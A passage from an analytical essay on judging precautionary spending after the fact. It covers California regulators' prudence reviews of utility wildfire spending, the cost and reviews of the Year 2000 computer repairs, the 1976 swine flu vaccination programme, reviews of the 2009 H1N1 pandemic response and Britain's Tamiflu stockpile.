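The penalised companies may have cut investment for reasons other than fear of further penalties. They had just lost a great deal of money, and a company that has built a plant nobody needs has little reason to build another. Neighbouring companies are a better test of whether penalties deter investment, because they had lost nothing. Most of them kept investing as before, so even very large penalties after the fact do not necessarily deter other companies. Legislators who cut one agency's budget over an unused precaution could not count on other agencies to carry on as before, because legislators rarely hold a hearing to establish whether the agency was careless or unlucky, and other agencies have to guess.

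### Paying to prevent wildfires

When a power company clears trees away from its lines, it lowers the chance of starting a fire but gets no extra electricity to sell. If no fire comes, nobody can be sure the work was necessary. Wildfire prevention therefore resembles other safety spending much more closely than a surplus power plant does. The California Public Utilities Commission now reviews billions of dollars of wildfire prevention work after companies have spent the money.

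The companies first submit a prevention plan to a separate state office. Approval of the plan does not settle who will pay for it. Each company later asks the commission to let it charge customers. Under the prudence test, the company must prove that it showed reasonable judgement given "what it knew or should have known at the time".

In February 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ruled on a request by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, to recover about $2.1 billion. The company had spent most of it in 2022 on fire prevention and on repairs after storms and other emergencies. The CPUC's *Decision Granting, in Part, Request by Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026) allowed $1.607 billion. PG&E and its opponents had settled everything except the tree work. The commission allowed $661.0 million of the $833.5 million in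 dispute and refused $172.5 million, about a fifth.

Nearly all of the refused money had gone on a programme of "enhanced" tree clearing, which went beyond routine trimming. PG&E had expected to cut down one tree for every nine it trimmed. In 2022 it cut down seven for every one it trimmed, and the programme cost $816 million instead of the forecast $386 million. By mid-2021 PG&E itself scored the programme at 2.5 for risk reduction per dollar, against about 3,500 for routine trimming. The company was also introducing settings that cut the power almost at once when something touches a line. It had estimated that these would remove 80% of the risk at a fraction of the cost.

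The consumer group TURN argued that PG&E had known all this by February 2022 at the latest, and asked the commission to refuse all $353.4 million that was open to review. PG&E replied that TURN was judging with hindsight. It said that it was still evaluating the new settings at the time, that it had promised the tree work in its approved plan, and that it thought it irresponsible to leave standing trees that its inspectors had already identified as a fire risk. It said it did not have a good enough analysis until August, and it decided to end the programme in October.

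The CPUC chose October, and refused the $162.45 million that PG&E had spent on the programme from the start of that month to the end of the year. It insisted that this was not hindsight, because by then the company knew the work was poor value and carried on anyway. The commission based its refusal on what PG&E's own analyses had shown, regardless of whether any fires had followed. But it still had to decide when the growing evidence amounted to knowledge, and the date greatly affected how much it could refuse. PG&E spent $715 million on the programme between March and December, so the commission could have refused the whole $353.4 million if it had accepted TURN's date.

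The other $10 million was for cutting down trees that PG&E's staff had marked only for trimming, because homeowners had asked for them to be removed. But the commission allowed $54.4 million for urgent tree work. It acknowledged that some of PG&E's decisions about rushed work might have looked unreasonable at another time, but reasoned that in 2021 and 2022 the companies were still learning which tools worked.

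PG&E had already lost a similar argument over the previous year's work. According to a later CPUC document, the commission refused $217 million for the company's enhanced tree clearing in 2021. PG&E has asked for a rehearing of the 2026 decision, arguing that the commission exceeded its powers.

The commission was tougher on San Diego Gas & Electric, a company with a much better safety record. The company asked for $284 million of operating costs and $1,188 million of capital spending on fire prevention between 2019 and 2022. In January 2026 the CPUC refused $206.1 million of the operating costs and $242.5 million of the capital spending, plus $16.9 million for work on the gas network. About $232 million of the refused total was for drone inspections and the resulting repairs, and the commission put off its final decision on those costs. The judge's draft, *Decision Addressing San Diego Gas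 & Electric Company's Track 2 Request* (Larsen, 2025), allowed almost all of the money for burying power lines, about $290 million, but nothing for a $24 million "fuels management" programme, which dealt with vegetation that could feed a fire, and none of the capital spending on firefighting aircraft.

A month before the vote, San Diego Gas & Electric's representative urged the commissioners to change an earlier draft. According to the transcript of the CPUC's *Oral Argument* (2025), he said the company had not caused a wildfire in 18 years. He said fires started by utilities between 2017 and 2022 had cost about $47 billion and killed 198 people, and that his company was responsible for none of it. He recalled that regulators in those years had kept telling the companies, "Do more. Go faster." He objected that the draft relied on hindsight and compared the companies' costs with what other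 companies paid later.

The 18 quiet years are weaker evidence than he suggested. The drones may have prevented a disaster, but the company may also have been lucky, or cheaper inspections might have been enough. Most of those years also came before the drones. His better argument was the list of faults that the drones found and inspectors on the ground had missed. He said some of these could each have caused $800 million or more of damage. Effective precautions usually leave little evidence of this kind, although here it comes from the company that wants the money. His complaint about changing standards also has some force, since a regulator who urges speed and later objects to the price is judging the spending by priorities that nobody had at the time. But urging a company to hurry does not oblige customers to pay for whatever it spends.

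Scott Hempling, a lawyer who filed a brief on the consumers' side in the Duquesne case and later ran a research institute for regulators, thinks there is no good time to judge whether a utility's spending is prudent. He writes in Power Magazine's *Prudence* that regulators know too little before the money is spent, and people accuse them of hindsight if they wait until afterwards. Reviewing a project while it is under way would mean helping to manage it every month. The companies' engineers also know far more than the regulator's staff, which makes regulators reluctant to judge harshly.

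Some Californians think their regulator is too lenient. The San Diego decision still raised the average monthly bill by about $5, according to E&E News' *San Diego utility scores rate hike to cover wildfire mitigation costs*. A 2026 bill in the California Legislature would fund outside audits of the companies' prevention spending. Its author calls the commission's review of the companies' plans "rubberstamping", according to a legislative analysis.

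Companies still have a strong reason to spend on prevention, because the penalties for a fire are much larger than the losses on disallowed work. Energy Central's *Preview of the California Public Utilities Commission's December 18, 2025 Voting Meeting* (2025) describes a proposed settlement over the 2018 Woolsey Fire that would permanently bar Southern California Edison from passing $3.7 billion of claims and legal costs on to customers. That is about 21 times the $172.5 million PG&E lost over its tree work. A company certain to lose $172.5 million on prevention would still come out ahead if the work cut the chance of a loss like Edison's by more than 4.7 percentage points. Tree clearing that hardly reduces the risk would not meet that threshold, and the enhanced programme may not have met it. A company that expects the regulator to disallow only its worst-value work can therefore keep paying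 for the rest.

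## How the Year 2000 computer repairs were judged

The Year 2000 computer repairs cost far more than PG&E's tree clearing, but nobody had to rule on whether customers should pay for them, as California's commission did for the tree clearing. The official verdicts came mainly from bodies that had urged everyone to do the repairs. The most detailed criticism came from an economist who in 1999 had already called the danger exaggerated.

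### The fault and the repairs

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. Many programs would therefore read 00 as 1900. In 1999, they could calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39, but in 2000 the same calculation would give −60. Programs that sorted records by date or checked whether a credit card had expired could fail for the same reason.

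Some failures came before 2000, because computers also handle future dates. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) describes a batch of corned beef with a use-by date of 00. In 1996 a computer calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date and rejected them.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes the main repairs. Programmers could expand every date to four digits, which was reliable but costly because they also had to change every connected system. Or they could keep two digits and have the program treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Many companies replaced the whole system instead. Engineers also had to check chips embedded in lifts, factory controls and other machines. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

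In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code. People expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents, so organisations that started late paid much less.

### What the work cost

The worldwide and American estimates below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of the British programme, gave the British figure in a written answer in Hansard (2001). The Australian figure is an official estimate that Quiggin quotes in *The Y2K scare* (2005).

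| Spending by | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole world** | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| **The whole world** | $320 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm |
| **The United States** | $150 billion to $225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
| **The United States** | $134 billion | IDC |
| **The United States** | About $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
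| **US federal government** | $8.34 billion | US Office of Management and Budget |
| **British central government** | £380 million | British government |
| **Australia** | A$12 billion | Australian government |

These figures are rough because nobody agreed on how to count the costs. Quiggin suspects that the Australian total is too high, since the federal government did more thorough work than most organisations and put its own cost at only A$544 million. The totals also include new software and hardware that organisations would have bought later anyway, as the US Commerce Department pointed out in 1999.

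### What the official reviews judged

The Senate committee published its final report on 29 February 2000, the day it disbanded. It called the spending justified because testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999 had convinced its members that the risks of doing less were too dire. This argument rests on the evidence available beforehand, so it would stand even if the danger had later turned out to be small.

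However, the committee was also defending its own advice, having held 35 hearings to get people to act. It did not estimate the losses that the repairs had prevented. It also reported that in late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The committee's argument therefore supports decisions based on the earlier figure, but not any chip checks that organisations kept paying for after they had the new one.

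In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, set out lessons for managing future projects. GAO staff took the quiet outcome as a success and asked what had produced it. Their evidence came from a meeting of 22 people from government and business, formal lessons from nine of the 24 main federal agencies, and other organisations' reviews. They did not check whether the agencies' accounts were valid.

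According to government figures, the share of the agencies' critical systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. This is good evidence that the agencies did the work, but it doesn't show how much of it was needed. GAO also had a stake in that question, because it had issued more than 160 reports and statements on how ready the government was.

The British government judged its programme mainly by the outcome. Its aim had been "no material disruption" to essential services, and because there was none, it concluded that the money had been well spent. It relied on each department's review of its own work, and on the views of the company it had set up to run the campaign and of the organisations responsible for essential services. The programme would have met its aim even if the computers had never had a fault, so the lack of disruption could not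 prove Beckett's claim to Parliament that "things did not go right by accident".

The British review gives some of the figures needed to judge the spending by what was known beforehand. The tax office spent £30 million, and a failure of its systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the repairs were worth the money if they cut the chance of failure by more than 10 percentage points. The government did not say how likely the failure had been.

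Britain's auditors at first concentrated on whether the country would be ready. By November 1999, when the National Audit Office published *The Millennium Threat*, they had turned to the remaining risks and to plans for keeping services running. In Australia, according to Quiggin, the only official accounting was a 17-page report and a press release, neither of which compared costs with benefits.

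### The case that much of the money was wasted

Quiggin would have repaired the most critical systems thoroughly and left most of the others until something went wrong, a policy known as "fix on failure". The dispute is therefore about the less critical systems.

His main evidence is that countries and firms that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Year 2000 body did not meet until February 1999. Months before 2000, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British group warned travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Midnight then passed in Europe without serious trouble, and small businesses and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few problems.

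Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, so their systems were handling the new dates. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied almost two failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even if all repairs stopped.

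Zero was a reasonable best estimate, but the true figure could have been higher. If failures occur independently, there is a 5% chance of seeing none when the true average is three, and three in 1999 would have meant five or six in 2000. Gartner also expected failures of embedded systems to peak at New Year, so 1999 was a poor guide to those.

By mid-1999, organisations had already spent most of the money. Thomas quotes an IDC estimate that the United States spent $34 billion on the repairs in 1999. That is about a quarter of IDC's $134 billion figure for the whole American effort. On these figures, organisations that recognised Quiggin's evidence in mid-1999 could have saved only part of that quarter, plus anything they would have spent later. Quiggin's argument that most of the money was wasted therefore depends mainly on hindsight, or on what people could have known earlier.

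### What the repairs found and what they missed

Thomas thinks calling the threat a hoax is completely wrong. He led the consultancy Deloitte's Year 2000 services for several years, so he too has a stake in the answer, but he gives specific examples. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. When Chrysler tested the date at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

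The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 of them used dates. Only about three of those, or 4%, had a problem with the year 2000. More than 99% of the controllers would have been fine, but Kraft could not know which ones without checking. It regarded all of them as critical because a faulty controller could leave food undercooked.

The Senate committee listed many faults that occurred despite the repairs, though it could not confirm all of them. A bank's computer problem delayed $50 million of Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The Pentagon lost data from its intelligence satellites for several hours, which Thomas blames on a botched Year 2000 repair.

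Companies had little reason to publicise their faults. Before New Year 2000, more than 70% of companies in American surveys said they had already had Year 2000 problems, but the public had heard about almost none of them. Defenders of the repairs can cite this as proof that the fault was real and widespread, while Quiggin sees it as proof that companies could easily fix most problems as they appeared.

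Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure while its effects can still be corrected. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told that they did not need further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition. By then it was too late to offer these women the tests.

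### How much the comparison between countries settles

Italy did more to prepare than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes a comparison by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body created under the United Nations. The center divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how much computer equipment it had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38.

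However, looking only at 1999 makes Italy's effort seem larger than it was, because Americans had been spending for years. IDC's total of $134 billion comes to about $780 per American line. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States.

Italy could also use repairs that others had paid for. Once a supplier had corrected a product, it could send the new version to customers everywhere. British Telecommunications told foreign phone companies which problems it had found, so those companies could concentrate on the repairs that mattered. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices. Some countries turned their computers' clocks back, and others kept extra staff ready to run services by hand.

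Quiggin replies that shared information should not have helped much if the danger lay in millions of separate devices that each needed checking. This is a good objection to the fears about embedded chips, and the late test results support it. The objection is weaker for widely used software, because a supplier could correct it once for everyone. He also asks why Australia did not copy Italy and save its money. A single country could have relied on repairs made elsewhere, but if every country had waited, there would have been none to use.

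The council that President Clinton had set up to coordinate the American effort suggested that countries that did little were less technically advanced and so less exposed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that the fault should have been worst in less advanced countries, because they relied more on old systems.

The comparison with Italy disproves the forecast that countries which started late would suffer badly. Even the Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". The comparison also makes it likely that businesses and governments wasted much of what they spent on checking low-risk equipment. But it can't show what would have happened if the Americans and British had waited too, because by the time Italy entered 2000, others had already repaired much of the common software.

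The evidence from small firms has a similar weakness, because most small firms in Britain had taken steps to prepare. According to the British government, 86% of small and medium-sized firms had finished their preparations or were on course by October 1999. Comparing these firms with the other 14% would be more useful than comparing Britain with Italy, because the two groups of firms used similar products and worked in the same economy.

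### Why institutions did not wait for faults to appear

Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' wish to avoid blame. Managers who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money but could take the blame for any serious breakdown. Arguing for repairing everything carried almost no risk, because managers could say that a quiet New Year proved the repairs had worked.

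In the simple model of a decision maker choosing a safeguard, *qW*, the expected criticism for waste, was therefore close to zero. Spending their organisations' money instead of their own gave managers another reason to overspend.

Federal managers also knew they would be held accountable if programmes stopped, the US Agriculture Department's chief information officer recalled in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000). By 1997 most audit firms had added to the pressure by telling clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that critical systems would work. According to Thomas, some suppliers exploited this demand for proof by refusing to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

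Organisations that skipped the repairs also risked lawsuits. Quiggin thinks that if their systems had failed, anyone who sued them would almost certainly have won, because jurors have little sympathy for people who ignore a known risk. He probably overstates this for the United States, where Congress passed a law in July 1999 to discourage frivolous Year 2000 lawsuits, though managers who set their budgets in 1997 or 1998 could not have relied on it.

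He also argues that the alarm was confined to English-speaking countries because courts there play a larger part in assigning blame. But the Senate committee noted that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Neither country is English-speaking or has a legal system like America's, so fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

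Quiggin adds that predictions of the end of civilisation made full repair look moderate, so officials could dismiss supporters of fix on failure as extremists on the other side. Sceptics took a personal risk by speaking up, but if they were right, the savings would go to everyone else.

### How the repairs came to look like a hoax

In January 2000, Nextgov suggested that people might remember the Year 2000 problem more for improving computer management than for the threat of catastrophe. In 2005, Quiggin wrote that most people accepted that the sceptics had been right. In 2017, Thomas complained that people cited the episode as an exaggerated threat and used it to argue against listening to experts on dangers such as climate change. Both men had taken sides before 2000 and neither measured public opinion, but they agree that it moved towards seeing the threat as exaggerated.

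Several things helped spread the idea that the problem was a hoax. Consultants and suppliers had made a lot of money, and some had sold people things they did not need. Governments had planned to run programmes for years but closed them within months. Organisations that had problems often kept quiet about them. In the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about theirs. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many.

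The public may also have confused official warnings with much wilder ones. The Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999) quotes the Senate committee's statement that talk of the death of civilisation was greatly exaggerated, but that the problem was "very real". The quiet New Year disproved the predictions of collapse but was much weaker evidence against the committee's more modest warning.

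These sources contain no evidence that this reputation reduced later spending on computer safety. Quiggin gives no figures for later budgets, and Thomas complains only about how people argue. GAO reported a shortage of money for protecting critical computer systems, but it relied on testimony from January 2000, too soon for the hoax story to have affected budgets. It also expected agencies to begin large computer projects they had postponed because of the repairs, so their total spending on computers could have risen whatever people thought of the Year 2000 work.

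## How reviews of influenza programmes affected later preparations

Governments had to prepare for the year 2000 only once, but influenza keeps coming back. A pandemic can start when a virus appears that few people are immune to. Since 1976, governments have more than once prepared for a pandemic that turned out milder than they feared or never came. Each time, reviewers examined the preparations, and governments then had to decide how much to prepare for the next pandemic.

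### The vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found an unfamiliar influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed between 20 and 40 million people. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that tests showed the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for fighting epidemics, and Donald Millar helped him run the vaccination programme that followed.

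The government's vaccine advisers met in March and concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. For once, the warning had come early enough to make vaccine before the influenza season, but production had to start soon. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would soon slaughter the roosters, after which they could not start again for several months.

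Sencer recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone. In his memo, he accepted that the spending might prove unnecessary, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided about $135 million. Newspapers reported $1.9 billion, 14 times as much, because Congress had put the money into a larger spending bill. According to Sencer and Millar, the public kept believing the wrong figure.

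Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what happened next from files and interviews. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government took over their legal risk, so vaccinations began only on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million of them had been vaccinated on one day, more than 100 would have died within 24 hours by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials should have published this figure before vaccinations began.

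In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, after vaccination. More cases followed. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, by which time more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Vaccination seemed to make the syndrome 11 times more likely, but the risk was only about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about one in two million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

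In 1918 about 2% of the people who caught influenza died, a risk 40,000 times as high as that of dying from Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 vaccination. Sencer and Millar are surely right that nobody would have stopped the vaccinations over the syndrome if the virus had been spreading. It wasn't, so the vaccinations had no benefit to justify even a tiny risk.

### How Sencer lost his job

Joseph Califano became the secretary responsible for health in January 1977 and decided within days to replace Sencer. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, he and his staff had asked outsiders for their views and concluded that ten years was long enough for one director and that the swine flu programme had made Sencer less effective. An official told Sencer of the decision privately on 4 February.

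Three days later the news leaked during a public meeting about influenza vaccine, with television cameras in the room. Reporters saw Califano take Sencer aside to talk by the wall and assumed Califano was firing him on the spot to distance himself from the programme. A leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer had been "canned for doing his job".

Sencer's time in the post was part of the reason for his removal, so it was not purely a penalty for an unneeded precaution. But his colleagues in Atlanta were appalled, and like the electricity companies in Lyon and Li's model, they could act only on what they thought he had been penalised for.

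### What the commissioned study criticized

Califano asked Neustadt, a political scientist who studied the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician, for lessons he could use. He did not want them to assign blame. They admitted that they worked knowing the pandemic had never come, but most of their criticisms would apply whatever the virus had done.

Neustadt and Fineberg's main complaint, set out in *Reflections*, the study's last chapter, was that Sencer had presented two decisions as a single choice with a single deadline. The government had about two weeks to decide whether to manufacture vaccine, because producers had to secure the eggs to grow it in, but it had months to decide whether to inject it into people. One of the advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it. Neustadt and Fineberg would have ordered production at once and made the vaccinations depend on a trigger that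 everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

Deciding separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people would not have saved much money. The vaccine contract alone was worth about $100 million, so storing the vaccine instead of using it would have saved at most a quarter of the budget. But it would have spared people the side effects and left the CDC with less to explain.

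The officials also had no agreed points at which to reconsider the programme. GAO recommended in 1977 that the health department set such points whenever it has to decide on very limited scientific data. Sencer replied that officials had in effect reconsidered three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg were not persuaded, because nobody had written down the plan's assumptions in March. These included that one dose per person would be enough, that the eggs would yield plenty of vaccine, that the states could cope and that no new liability law would be needed. As long as a pandemic remained possible, Ford had no grounds for changing his mind. Alexander, an adviser, had asked Sencer what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead, but never got an answer.

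No one gave Ford a probability of a pandemic. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the most senior health official, were proud of refusing to estimate one, because they thought it unscientific. Yet almost everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic less likely than not. The most likely result was therefore a large vaccination campaign with some side effects and no disease. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Sencer had considered how this would affect the CDC's reputation.

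Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, described the group's reasoning with a table of four cases. Public health suffered only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The other three cases, including a programme without a pandemic, all served public health. Anyone who reasons this way will always choose the programme, because the table lists no harm from an unnecessary one. Some 380 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome would have been a reason to include such harm.

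If a deadly pandemic had come, some of the programme's other faults would have dominated any review. Trials showed that children needed two doses of a particular formulation, but by November there was enough of it for only one child in 12. Most private doctors had heard little from the CDC and gave few vaccinations. Because no pandemic came, attention went to the vaccinations that people had received rather than to those they had missed.

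### Sencer and Millar's defence

Sencer and Millar published their account 30 years later, when governments were worrying about bird flu. They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. The programme's direct cost was less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, and a pandemic could have cost far more.

They were less certain about the decision to begin vaccinating, which they called worthy of "serious question and debate". Their reason for not waiting was that the virus might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. A quiet spring did not prove the danger had passed, because in 1918 the first outbreak came in April and widespread outbreaks came only in late summer.

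The strength of this defence depends on how quickly the states could have acted after a second outbreak. Sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that two months would have been enough to plan and vaccinate, but that estimate was never tested, and the actual programme makes it doubtful. After six months of preparation, the programme reached about a fifth of the population in 11 weeks. People would have come forward faster if others had been dying, but children would still have needed two doses. On the other hand, a delay like the one in 1918 would have left several months between the trigger and the worst of the disease. Storing the vaccine was probably the better choice even on what Sencer knew at the time, but he had a serious argument against it.

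### What the government did next

Califano faced his first influenza decision two weeks after taking office. Another strain, A/Victoria, had caused an outbreak in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the suspended swine flu vaccine. He called a public meeting of experts, some from outside the influenza field, and followed their advice to release the mixture for people at high risk. Newspapers that had attacked the 1976 programme praised him.

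For the following winter, the government again left influenza vaccine to private manufacturers. By early 1978, however, officials were planning a permanent federal programme for high-risk groups, which influenza specialists had wanted for years. The affair made later programmes smaller and more open, but it also gave influenza a more prominent place in federal policy.

The 1976 swine flu programme's effect on the public is less clear. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* blames the programme for "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Neustadt and Fineberg thought in 1978 that the effect was small and perhaps even positive, since millions of people may have heard of influenza vaccination for the first time, but they added that nobody had good information. They worried more about the CDC, which journalists no longer considered above suspicion.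 If there was a backlash, the paralysis cases alone could explain it, even if the wasted money had no effect.

### Three reviews of the 2009 pandemic

From late 2003, governments prepared for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The virus that spread from Mexico in April 2009 was H1N1, and most people who caught it did not need hospital care. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance.

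Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, investigated the response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together legislators from 47 countries (*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn 2010). Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed Britain's response for its four governments (*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine 2010). An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme with Neustadt, assessed WHO's own performance (*Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, WHO 2011).

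| | Main question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flynn** | Was the response proportionate, and were the decisions open and free of commercial influence? | Two public hearings, a visit to WHO and published criticism | Waste, needless fear and serious secrecy |
| **Hine** | How well did Britain's governments make strategic decisions together? | More than 700 documents and almost 100 interviews | "Proportionate and effective" |
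| **WHO committee** | How well did WHO and the international health rules work? | Testimony, interviews and internal WHO documents | Good in many ways, with some failings and no misconduct |

Flynn noticed that the critics' arguments all ultimately concerned the gap between a fairly mild disease and a very large response. He also acknowledged that people can tell only in retrospect how severe a pandemic is. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2010) was less careful when it adopted his conclusions in June 2010, announcing "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the danger.

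Some of Flynn's criticisms do not depend on the outcome. WHO kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, so nobody outside could check their links to vaccine manufacturers. In May 2009, weeks before it declared a pandemic, WHO removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Flynn also asked why WHO had kept its highest alert in force after evidence had shown the disease was mild. Klaus Stöhr, who had worked on WHO's pandemic plans until 2007, thought WHO had missed signs from the southern hemisphere during the summer.

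Fineberg's committee answered that critics could fairly judge decisions only by what people knew at the time. In one early study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August 2009, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The midpoint of that range turned out to be five times too high, which implies about 12,000 deaths, but 87% of the dead were under 65. The committee concluded that the severity was still very uncertain when governments had to order vaccine.

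This is a good defence of the orders, although hospital figures are a poor guide to the typical case because people with mild illness stay at home. It is a weaker defence of what WHO did later in the year. The committee agreed with Flynn about the secrecy and the confusing definition, but found no sign that companies had influenced any decision. It also pointed out that WHO had delayed declaring the pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

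The committee did not examine whether the response had been worth its cost, so it could not refute the charge of waste. Fineberg nevertheless wrote in the preface that none of its recommendations would cost more than doing nothing. That may be true, but his committee had not calculated the costs.

### Britain's bill

Hine promised to use hindsight "sparingly". She judged the preparations good value because vaccine costs little compared with the value of the lives it can save. Most of the people she interviewed had taken part in the response or watched it closely, so they had reasons to judge it favourably.

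The UK government spent £1.24 billion on swine flu, or about £20 per person. According to The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, £654 million of this went on preparing for a pandemic and £587 million on responding to it, and England alone was left with more than 20 million unused doses of vaccine. One critic called the response a "hugely expensive farce".

Straight Statistics complained in *Flu deaths* that Hine had cleared everybody of blame. It compared the 457 British deaths from the 2009 virus with the 12,000 that the health department attributed to influenza in an ordinary year. The comparison is probably unfair, because doctors had identified the 457 individually, while seasonal totals are normally statistical estimates. It also leaves out that the 2009 virus killed healthy children and pregnant women.

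Hine's most useful criticism concerned the vaccine contracts. Before signing, Britain could choose any amount from 30 million to 132 million doses. Afterwards, one manufacturer, Baxter, would let it cancel part of the order, but the other, GSK, refused. She recommended contracts that let the government change the quantity later. Neustadt and Fineberg had drawn a similar lesson from the 1976 programme in their 1978 study, in which they favoured ordering vaccine early and deciding later whether to use it.

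Hine also objected to the phrase "reasonable worst case". Planners had chosen a reasonable worst value for each part of the forecast and then combined them. If a virus's spread, its deadliness and the number of patients it puts in intensive care each had a one in ten chance of being as bad as the planners assumed, and the three were independent, the chance of all three being that bad would be one in 1,000. In practice they are probably linked, but the combination is still much less likely than any one of its parts. The full worst case was 750,000 extra deaths, and Hine told ministers to decide openly whether they were willing to pay to prepare for it.

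Britain adopted a new influenza strategy in 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and that the government had virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. Anger about overspending in 2009 cannot easily explain this failure, because the planners' mistake was to keep preparing for influenza.

### The Tamiflu stockpile

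The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) reported that Britain's health department had bought nearly 40 million units of the antiviral drug Tamiflu for £424 million between 2006 and 2013. Hine had already found no clear record of why the government decided to hold enough antivirals for 80% of the population.

Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, examined the Tamiflu stockpile in *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014). Its members were concerned that manufacturers could legally withhold the full results of drug trials. Experts disagreed about whether Tamiflu prevented complications or deaths. Richard Bacon, a committee member, told Channel 4 that the case for the stockpile rested on judgement rather than evidence that the drug would work in a pandemic.

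This objection does not depend on whether the pandemic was mild. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance of a severe pandemic before the drug expires, and that the stockpile would be worth £2 billion in that pandemic if the drug works and nothing if it does not. If the government is 90% sure that the drug works, the stockpile is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × £2 billion = £540 million, more than its price. If the government is only 50% sure, the stockpile is worth £300 million, less than its price, and the government should not buy it. Missing trial results could therefore matter as much as the chance of a pandemic.

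The department also wrote off £74 million of the stock, about a sixth of what it had spent, because the health service had kept poor records, according to the committee's summary quoted in StatsChat's *But does it work?* (2014). That money would have been wasted even if a severe pandemic had occurred.

### France's vaccines and masks

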